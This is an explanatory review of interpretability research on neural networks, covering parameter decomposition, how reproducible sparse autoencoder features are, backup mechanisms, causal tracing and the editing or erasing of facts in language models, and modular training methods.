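| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| Dense inputs in all directions | 2 | 2 |

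If the data contain only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the preference for few parts selects the standard split. With dense inputs, nearly every input needs both parts whichever split we use, so the splits tie. The same is true at every other angle of rotation, so there are infinitely many equally good answers. VPD's frequency loss can't break the tie, because all the parts are in use almost all the time. A run would return whichever split its random starting point led to.

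Sparse inputs don't always determine a single best split either. Suppose the inputs to the identity matrix come one at a time and lie along the five directions of a pentagon, like the features in Elhage and colleagues' toy network. A rank-one part is inactive only on inputs perpendicular to its reading direction, so each of two parts can be inactive on at most one of the five inputs. The best splits therefore use only one part for each of two inputs and both parts for the other three. Those two inputs can be chosen in ten ways, and all ten splits are equally good.

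### Agreement between runs of VPD

Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD on their language model with different random seeds and compared the resulting decompositions. For each direction in one decomposition, they found the direction in the other with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. The average was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions.

A similarity of 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, is well above chance in the model's 768-dimensional activation space. Two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, ignoring the sign. Taking the best of about 1,600 candidates, the average number available per matrix, would raise this to about 0.12. Bushnaq and colleagues measured 0.13 for untrained decompositions, and this is the baseline to compare with.

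| What they compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| Untrained VPD, writing or reading directions | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Transcoders trained to copy activations | 0.81 |
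| Cross-layer transcoders trained to copy activations | 0.61 |

The figure for whole subcomponents is lower because the same partner has to match in both its reading and writing directions. The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of these directions, so a similarity of about 0.53 in each would give 0.28. Clustering the subcomponents into larger components raised the agreement only to 0.32.

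These averages don't show how the disagreement is distributed across subcomponents. Most subcomponents might have a rough counterpart in the other run, or half might have a close counterpart and the rest none. The second case would be better, because researchers could then pick out the half that recurs.

Bushnaq and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the modest scores. The first is the training target. Transcoders trained to copy each layer's activations agree much better between runs than VPD does, while those trained on the final output do slightly worse. Copying activations gives a method more to match, but some of those activations don't affect the output, and Bushnaq and colleagues think these are only noise from superposition. VPD is not normally trained to copy activations, which may reduce its agreement between runs.

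The other explanation is that a network may have no single set of parts. Networks may learn so well because many different settings of their weights work. Bushnaq and colleagues think a network may likewise have a space of equally good decompositions, all mechanistically faithful. They would like runs to agree but care more about faithfulness.

That would be more convincing if existing decompositions were already faithful. Long searches for damaging masks still break VPD's decomposition, so two runs may differ because neither has reached a good solution.

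Agreement between runs would not by itself prove that a decomposition is right. Singular value decomposition returns the same parts every time, apart from their signs, if the singular values are all different, but it can't separate mechanisms in superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Sparse autoencoders are the usual kind of sparse dictionary. An encoder turns a layer's activations into a list of numbers called latents, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) asked how many latents two sparse autoencoders have in common.

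Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random starting weights. They then used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one autoencoder with a different latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. This is stricter than Bushnaq and colleagues' measure, which lets several directions share one best match. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

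Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. The similarities fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of weak matches, so few latents had a similarity near the average. The shared proportion was 30 per cent for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model.

Paulo and Belrose trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, bringing the total to nine, and found that about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This proportion fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If each run found a different sample from one long list of features, enough runs should eventually cover the list. Nine runs are too few to show where the proportion would level off, but they give little sign that the runs have nearly covered such a list.

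Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other run responded to odd characters inside words. Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, though.

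How much two runs agree depends on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a design that keeps a fixed number of the largest latents. Runs of older designs, which instead penalise the total size of the latents, agreed more, and earlier studies of small autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent of latents in common. Training for longer also improved agreement, but adding latents reduced it, which counts against the hope that larger dictionaries will converge on the true features.

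### Thousands of explanations for one small network

If a network is small enough to search exhaustively, differing results can't be blamed on training that stopped too early. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations using both of the common approaches.

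In the first search, they started from the network's wiring:

1. List the possible subnetworks, each made of some of the neurons and connections.
2. Run each one alone, with everything else deleted, and keep those that still compute XOR perfectly.
3. For each survivor, list every way to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with their activations.

This produced 85 perfect subnetworks with an average of 536 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.

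In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. They took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. To test a placement of those values, they gave the chosen neurons the values they would have on another input and checked that the output changed as it should under the algorithm. They found 159 placements that passed every check, including at least one for each algorithm.

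Both totals include explanations that overlap. For example, two subnetworks that differ by a single connection count as two explanations. But the explanations also differ on important points, such as which steps the network takes and where it takes them, and they all get a perfect score.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from the wiring, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had only one placement of an algorithm, and none had only one reading of a subnetwork. The wiring figures are underestimates because the search left out the densest subnetworks, which would have taken too long to list.

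Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations, however, when they trained a network to do more tasks at once. In networks with three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly with each increase in the number of logic gates up to four, and they detected no further change beyond that. A language model performs far more than four tasks, so it may have fewer possible explanations than a network with spare capacity and one simple task. Méloux and colleagues also tried a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid subnetworks in its last few layers alone. They accept that toy results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple explanations to disappear should show why.

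Their first search is also lenient in the same way as the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues. Requiring mechanistic faithfulness would probably rule out some of the 85 subnetworks, but these results don't show how many would remain.

### Backups and self-repair

A network can also have several mechanisms for one job. Suppose two parts each supply a value of 1 and a later step caps their total at 1. Removing either part leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. Someone who removes one part at a time will conclude that the network needs neither. The double-addition network of Csordás and colleagues may have worked like this.

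Mechanistic faithfulness is violated by this mistake, because if both parts had a causal importance of 0, the masks could remove them together. A decomposition can fix this equally well by rating either part as needed and the other as unneeded. Redundancy therefore also creates ties, which two runs may settle differently.

Some backups stay quiet until something goes wrong. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported an early case in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a coat to", where the model should continue with "Anna". Certain attention heads copy the remaining name to the output. Other heads don't normally do this, but they take over when researchers knock out the regular ones. In an idealised version, the contributions look like this:

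| Switched on | Main part adds | Backup adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Main part only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Backup only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the main part contributes to the intact network's output. Yet a decomposition that rates the backup as needed and the main part as unneeded would pass every permitted ablation, because the backup compensates for whatever the mask removes. Its penalty would be no higher than the correct decomposition's. In this idealised case, ablation can't show which part the network was using.

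Repair in real networks is usually incomplete. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with 7 billion weights from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that each required a fact. They recorded how much each layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred next token. Then they replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt and measured the direct effects of the later layers again.

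Disrupting an attention layer often made a later attention layer push the correct token harder. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. When the disrupted layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If such a layer had been adding 10 to the score, removing it would lower the score by only about 3. An ablation test would still detect the layer, but would make it look much less important than it is.

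The researchers who found the backup heads had suggested that dropout might be responsible, since it switches off neurons at random during training and so makes substitutes useful. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. They speculate that training occasionally breaks parts of the network, which would also make backups useful, but have no direct evidence.

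Measuring a layer's direct effect in the intact network avoids crediting the backup, but it misses indirect effects. Early layers act almost entirely through later ones, so their direct effects are close to zero even though ablating them does a lot of damage.

Compensation also happens when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the running total of activations that passes through a transformer. In five of the seven model families they tested, all but GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, so if both contributions are equally large, the later layer cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The pattern was absent early in pretraining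 and appeared as pretraining went on.

When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. Ablating a part that writes something can therefore have little effect, because the next layer then has less to undo. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. If they are right, a list of a network's parts must either include candidate features that never reach the output or omit machinery that runs on nearly every token.

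### One correct decomposition or several useful ones?

Some researchers write as though decomposition discovers parts that already exist in the network. When Bushnaq and colleagues introduced SPD, they said that parts that meet its requirements "comprise the network's mechanisms". *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) criticizes activation-based methods for lacking a canonical way to factor a model, and gives this as a reason to look in the weights instead. Repeatability also matters for safety. Paulo and Belrose point out that some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and use the list to verify that the model will never lie. They couldn't guarantee this with a list that changes with the random seed.

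Paulo and Belrose regard a set of features as one useful way to divide up the activations, and don't expect it to be exhaustive or universal. Méloux and colleagues set out the case for accepting this. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If an explanation of a network lets people predict and control its behaviour, perhaps it doesn't matter that another explanation would work equally well.

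Defenders of a single answer can reply that the worst examples come from weak criteria. Sparse autoencoders don't have to account for the network's weights at all, and the XOR subnetworks only had to work with everything else deleted. Adding requirements should remove alternatives, as it did when Méloux and colleagues gave their networks more gates to compute. When the toy networks had known columns, SPD recovered them almost exactly using its full set of requirements. On this view, a similarity of 0.5 between runs is a sign that the method needs more work.

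Even perfect criteria and perfect training would leave ties. With dense inputs, nothing distinguishes one rotation of the identity matrix from another, and two interchangeable copies of a mechanism will always have two equally short descriptions. Researchers also choose the criteria, and raising the importance penalty or changing the measure of simplicity can produce different parts from the same weights. Bushnaq and colleagues now doubt that every network has a single set of true mechanisms.

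This reply seems right about what to expect in general, but it doesn't show that ties cause most of the disagreement seen so far. Some mechanisms may well have only one good description, particularly if they are rarely active and have no backup. Repeating the decomposition is a practical way to look for them, since a part that appears in run after run is less likely to be an accident of one starting point. The parts that don't reappear also matter, because an engineer who deletes everything one run associates with a dangerous skill may leave behind a backup that another run would have listed.

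## Does locating knowledge make it possible to edit it?

Where a network recalls a fact is a poor guide to where editing that fact will work. Researchers can make a model give a new answer by changing weights in any of many places, including some that seem to play no part in recalling the old answer. Location matters more when researchers want to erase knowledge, or to change one behaviour without affecting others. Parameter decomposition has recently produced edits with very small side effects, but only for short memorised phrases in small models.

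### Tracing a fact through a model

Causal tracing looks for the activations that carry a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, using prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The method runs the model three times:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save all the activations.
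2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Space Needle". The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. Run it with the same noise, but restore the saved activations at one token and one layer.

The indirect effect of the restored activations is the amount of probability they bring back:

$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{noise, restored}}(\text{Seattle})-P_{\text{noise}}(\text{Seattle})$$

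If the noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and the restored activations raise it to 0.5, their indirect effect is 0.4.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations in layer 15 at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring the output of MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

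### Writing a new fact into one matrix

To test this account, Meng and colleagues edited the weights with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP block, *W*, as a lookup table. The key **k** is the pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces, and the value is the output *W***k**. ROME first searches for a new value **v** that would make the model give the desired answer. It then changes the matrix so that the subject's key returns this value:

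$$\hat W = W+\frac{(\mathbf v-W\mathbf k)\,(C^{-1}\mathbf k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\mathbf k)^\top\mathbf k}$$

ROME uses the matrix *C*, which records which keys are common in ordinary text, to protect the values stored under those keys. Suppose the edited subject's key is (1, 0) and another subject's key is (0.6, 0.8). Without *C*, the other subject would receive 60 per cent of the change, because the keys overlap. If we calculate *C* from these two keys, *C*<sup>−1</sup>**k** is (1, −0.75). Its dot product with the first key is 1 and with the second is 0, so only the edited subject's value changes. A real model has many more subjects than the matrix has dimensions, so ROME can reduce this interference but not eliminate it.

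Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false facts, such as the Space Needle being in Paris. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for the edited subject, and how often it still gave the old answer a higher probability for similar subjects, where that answer remained correct.

| Method | New answer, original prompt (per cent) | New answer, rephrased prompt (per cent) | Old answer, similar subjects (per cent) |
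|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

On average, ROME's edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, as causal tracing had suggested. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

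### Edits that work in the wrong place

Tracing and editing results can agree on average even if tracing is uninformative about individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared them fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They used ROME to edit 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly, and tried each edit in nine different layers. If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, it should succeed more often in layers with a large tracing effect for that fact.

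Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. In layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

ROME scored above 96 per cent on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also explained little with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never explained more than a further 3.2 per cent.

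A layer can matter for recall without being the best one to edit, because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 to the score for "Seattle". An edit that makes layer 6 add 10 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer without changing layer 15. Tracing would correctly identify layer 15 as the source of "Seattle", but layer 6 would still be a good place to edit. Hase and colleagues propose an explanation of this kind, but they find it puzzling that an edit can work in so many layers when later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones.

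Most later work also finds tracing unreliable for choosing a layer. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried every layer to find the best one for each fact, then looked for the single layer that worked best for a whole dataset. In one of the hardest cases, biographical facts in GPT-2 XL, editing accuracy was 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best single layer, and 0.69 with a layer chosen by causal tracing. The best single layer had an advantage because Datta and colleagues chose it using the test results, but they found that layers chosen on other data also worked well.

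Tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing located a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded.

Some results are more favourable. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), editing traced layers scored 75.0 on a detailed test of generalisation, compared with 70.9 for editing the last three layers, but did slightly worse on the matching test of side effects. However, the last three layers are a weak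 alternative, and Datta and colleagues' results suggest that choosing layers by trying edits directly would be a harder baseline to beat.

### Does a successful edit reveal the location?

Many researchers check a proposed location by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning on truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to their outputs made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit at 16 random heads did much less, so the selected heads initially seemed to have a special role.

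Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using a rank-one LoRA restricted to those heads. With these stronger edits, editing random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and about as well as editing every head. They also tried editing single heads. For five of 24 heads chosen at random, editing that head alone worked as well as editing the full model, and none of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

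A trained edit can succeed by adding a new influence at one point in the network, even if the original behaviour did not depend on that point. To support a claim that the knowledge is located there, researchers would need to show at least that similar edits elsewhere work less well.

### Erasing needs the location more than overwriting does

In the Seattle example, layer 15 still adds to the score for "Seattle" after the edit. The old answer might therefore be recoverable, which matters to someone who wants to delete private information but may not matter to someone updating a fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposed editing the stage where a model looks up a fact, because if a later stage were blocked instead, the fact could still be read another way.

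Testing such ideas requires a model in which the location of the knowledge is known. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) created such models by training language models on invented personal details and controlling which weights could learn them. It divided 1,200 fictional people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5 per cent of the weights, drawn from most of the model. Text about a group could change only that group's weights. Methods for removing knowledge then had to erase what the model had learned about three groups and preserve what it had learned about the other three.

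Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by how well its weight changes distinguished the right weights from the others. A perfect method scores 1 and an indiscriminate one 0.5. On email addresses in a billion-weight model, none of the three existing methods scored above 0.515, even though the best of them suppressed the addresses well. A simple method given the locations of the right weights scored 0.915. It matched or beat the others at suppressing the addresses, and further fine-tuning brought fewer of them back. For phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, however, it resisted recovery no better than the best existing method.

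These results don't contradict Hase and colleagues' finding about erasure. Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to locate the fact, then measured whether the model still gave the old answer, not whether someone could recover it. Boglioni and colleagues also built unusually clear locations into their models, and they acknowledge that an ordinary model may not store memories in such specific places.

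The success of an edit also depends on how much the target knowledge overlaps with other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and removal methods fixed and found that models with more disentangled knowledge lost less of what they should have kept. This is a reason to look for parts that separate knowledge better than whole layers or heads do.

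### Changing one write direction by hand

VPD's subcomponents are small enough to edit individually. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. The language model completes an opening such as ":" or ";" with various characters, and the researchers wanted it to predict "o" every time, as in the surprised face ":o". Linking ":" to "o" would not work, because most colons are not part of emoticons.

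The researchers found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, and chose one to edit. They kept its reading direction and replaced its writing direction with one that affects the score for "o". The subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons, so the new direction had to point away from "o" to raise that score. For example, an activation of −2 multiplied by a writing strength of −3 adds 6 in the direction of "o".

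The edit made "o" much more likely. Bushnaq and colleagues measured its side effects by the KL divergence from the original model, both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on all text where the subcomponent wasn't needed. They compared the edit with LoRAs trained on the same matrix to predict "o" while leaving the surrounding tokens unchanged.

| Training examples for the LoRA | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across all text |
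|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA better | Manual edit better |
| 947 | LoRA better | LoRA better |

With enough examples, ordinary fine-tuning beat the edit based on the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues also call their example "cherry picked", because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. In the editing technique's defence, it was the first they tried, and they chose the new direction without accounting for how the fourth layer would respond to it.

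Bushnaq and colleagues also relied on the decomposition to train the LoRAs, because they found the training examples by looking for places where the subcomponent was needed. Someone without VPD would have had to collect the emoticons another way, which is easy but could be much harder for a behaviour that nobody knows how to label.

### Decomposing only what chosen text needs

Decomposing a whole model is an expensive way to find one subcomponent to edit. In targeted parameter decomposition (tPD), Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the parts that process a chosen set of inputs. The training procedure has five steps:

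1. Choose the target data, which can be anything from a single prompt to all text of a certain kind. Take a second stream of ordinary data from the text the model was trained on.
2. Give each weight matrix a limited number of rank-one subcomponents. Put everything they leave out into a catch-all remainder, as in VPD.
3. On target data, search for the most damaging way to ablate the remainder and the unneeded subcomponents. The output should stay the same, so the needed subcomponents have to do the work without the remainder.
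4. On ordinary data, leave the remainder fully on and ablate the unneeded subcomponents by random amounts. The output should again stay the same.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and their causal importances to reduce the errors from steps 3 and 4, with a penalty on importance for both kinds of data. Then repeat with new batches.

VPD requires the model to work without the remainder on every input, whereas tPD lets the remainder hold any mechanism that the target data do not use. Training moves these mechanisms out of the subcomponents because they avoid the importance penalty in the remainder.

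The ordinary data may seem unnecessary if the aim is only to explain the target data. A small example shows what goes wrong without them. Take the matrix diag(2, 3), and suppose that the only target input is (1, 0), which should give (2, 0). Any rank-one part of the form

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}2&2a\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

gives this output, whatever the value of *a*, because the target input never reaches the second column. If *a* happens to be 5, deleting *P* from the matrix changes the output for (0, 1) from (0, 3) to (−10, 3). The part explains the target input perfectly, and removing it damages an unrelated one.

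Step 4 exposes the problem once (0, 1) appears in the ordinary data, because the subcomponent must then either have a high importance on that input, which adds to the penalty, or stop responding to it. Setting *a* to 0 solves this with no downside and gives the sensible part, diag(2, 0).

In the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, Vigouroux and Sharkey used three of the inputs as targets and recovered exactly the three corresponding mechanisms in the input matrix. This took about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for a full decomposition. It worked with as few as five subcomponents, while a full decomposition needs at least 100.

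### Two lines of Python

Vigouroux and Sharkey had no known answer to check against in a language model, so they tested whether the results were consistent. They used the same four-layer model as Bushnaq and colleagues and only two target prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Both are common in Python programs, and the model completes them with the usual abbreviations, "np" and "pd".

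Two runs with different random seeds agreed strongly, particularly on the reading directions, and they agreed more closely than two full decompositions of the model had. They agreed less on the writing directions in the query and key matrices. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that these two matrices can change together, since a query and a key still match if both rotate in the same way.

They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. If the parts are real, decomposing it for both prompts together should give roughly the parts found for each prompt alone, combined. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint decomposition, 18 had a strong match only in the numpy run, 19 only in the pandas run, and 32 in both. The remaining eight had no strong match.

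The agreement is encouraging, but finding the parts used on two prompts is much easier than decomposing a whole model. The same prompts use at least 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition, so tPD must have merged many of them. If two mechanisms always work together in the same proportions on the target data, one rank-one part can replace both. A part can therefore be reproducible for a given set of targets without being a basic unit of the network. Finding finer parts requires target data that use the mechanisms in different proportions.

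### A submodel for one language

The broader test used CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. Using about 7 per cent of the full decomposition's compute, tPD found 1,638 subcomponents for CSS, of which about 90 were needed at a typical token. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran a model made only of these subcomponents. Its KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. On English, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

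The submodel has kept much more knowledge of CSS than of anything else. But its divergence on CSS is 0.6, more than flattening a 90–10 prediction to 50–50 would cause, so even on CSS it is a rough copy of the full model.

Deleting CSS from the full model is a different task, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents also process other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore looked for subcomponents that were often active on CSS but rarely on general text. One helped predict units such as "px" after a number, and another was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Ablating such subcomponents one at a time damaged predictions on CSS and left predictions on other languages almost unchanged. This shows that parts of the model's CSS ability can be removed separately, but not that anyone can yet remove the whole ability cleanly.

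### Erasing and swapping completions

For direct edits, Vigouroux and Sharkey returned to the two Python prompts using a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million weights outside its token embeddings. They found 248 subcomponents, of which some affected only the numpy prompt, some only the pandas prompt, and others both. The shared ones included general-purpose subcomponents, such as those active at the beginning of every line.

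Ablating the subcomponents specific to one prompt completely suppressed that prompt's completion, while the KL divergence from the original model on other text stayed below 0.01. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same model using only the two prompts, without ordinary data, the subcomponents still reproduced the correct completions, but ablating any of them had large side effects on other text.

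They then tried to make the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They chose two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas. One pair was in an attention matrix that copies information forward, and the other was in an MLP output matrix. The edit swapped the writing directions within each pair and kept the reading directions, so that each prompt would trigger the other's output. It also rescaled the writing directions to allow for differences in activation. For example, if the numpy subcomponent has an activation of 4 and the pandas one an activation of 2, the pandas writing direction has to be halved when it is moved to the numpy subcomponent.

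The completions swapped as predicted, including when the lines appeared in longer programs. The divergence stayed below 0.1 on most other tokens, even in unrelated places where the model had already predicted "np" or "pd".

This is stronger evidence than the success of a trained edit, because Vigouroux and Sharkey worked out the change from the decomposition instead of searching for weights that produced the desired answer. They also tried only these two pairs, so they did not pick the successes from a longer list of attempts. But they did not try similar swaps at other locations, and they compared their erasures only with those from the target-only decomposition. Their results don't show whether ROME or a well-trained LoRA could have done equally well.

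### From memorised phrases to knowledge

The two completions are also easy targets. Each is a fixed response to a short sequence of tokens, and success means changing one predicted token. Knowledge of a person or a branch of chemistry can be worded in many ways and support many conclusions. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that editing such knowledge will require more careful work on both the target data and the edits. The 12-layer model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, so it is unclear how the method would behave in a model large enough to know much about chemistry.

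Backup mechanisms are a particular problem for tPD. When two mechanisms are interchangeable, the importance penalty favours keeping only one, and the other ends up in the remainder. An engineer who deletes every subcomponent for a fact would therefore miss the backup.

Vigouroux and Sharkey devised a rough test for whether other parts of a model compensate for an ablated subcomponent. They ablated the subcomponent in the full model, then again with the remainder and the unneeded subcomponents switched off. If the damage is much greater the second time, something in the full model was probably compensating. They first tried the test on a toy network they had trained to learn the same copying task in two separate layers. The decomposition had missed many of the duplicate parts, and the test detected them.

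In the 12-layer model, the test found no sign of missing backups for the Python completions. For CSS, there was preliminary evidence that some redundant mechanisms had ended up in the remainder. The test is informative for only a small fraction of subcomponents, because it requires the backup to compensate almost completely in the full model. It could therefore miss a partial backup that preserves some of the knowledge an engineer meant to remove.

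## Can training make a network divide itself without labels?

Training can make a network divide itself, but the parts often don't match jobs a person would name, and making them readable can take a great deal of computing power. Penalties on connections have produced tidy modules mainly in toy networks. Language models with nearly all their weights at zero contain circuits that people can follow from end to end, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Mixtures of experts need much less, and in 2026 one learned to handle subjects such as mathematics or health using only a quarter of its experts.

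### Charging for long connections

A long connection in a brain takes up space and energy, which favours keeping neurons that communicate close together. The neurons in an artificial network have no positions, and any two in the same layer can trade places, along with their weights, without changing the output. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each neuron a position and added a charge for the length of every connection. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), minimises

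$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,\qquad d_{ij}=a\,|x_i-x_j|+h.$$

Here *w<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight between neurons *i* and *j* in neighbouring layers, *x* is a neuron's position along its layer, and *h* is the gap between layers. The constant *a* sets how much sideways distance adds to a connection's length, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. BIMT also penalises the fixed offsets that each layer adds. If *a* is 0, every connection has the same length and the formula becomes ordinary L1 regularisation.

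BIMT also swaps neurons. In the four-neuron network from the clustering example, the weights between A and C and between B and D are 4, and the other two are 1 and −1. Suppose A is at position 0, B is at position 1, and *a* and *h* are both 1. If D is at position 0 and C at position 1, the strong connections have length 2 and the weak ones length 1, for a total cost of 8 + 8 + 1 + 1 = 18. Swapping C and D lowers the cost to 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 without changing what the network computes.

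Gradient descent would struggle to make this change, because gradually moving a job from one neuron to another may make the predictions worse along the way. In most of their experiments, Liu and colleagues therefore tried swaps for the most strongly connected neurons in each layer every 200 training steps.

### Modules that a person can see

Some of the first tests used small networks that learned mathematical formulas. In one test, the first output depended only on inputs 2 and 4, and the second only on inputs 1 and 3. BIMT produced two parallel modules with no visible connections between them.

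In another test, the outputs were *x*<sub>1</sub>², *x*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>2</sub>² and *x*<sub>1</sub>² + *x*<sub>2</sub>² + *x*<sub>3</sub>². After training, one layer had only three active neurons, one for each square, and the outputs shared them. The LSTM of Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, had learned addition twice. BIMT penalizes a second copy, but this test was also easier, because all three outputs needed squares of the same inputs.

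| Task | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas (loss) | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Shared squares (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance between two points (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Addition modulo 59 (accuracy, per cent) | 100 | 100 |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy, per cent) | 98.5 | 98.0 |

Liu and colleagues describe the loss in performance as modest or absent. That is fair for the accuracies, but the error on two of the formulas grew about 8-fold and 11-fold, though it stayed small.

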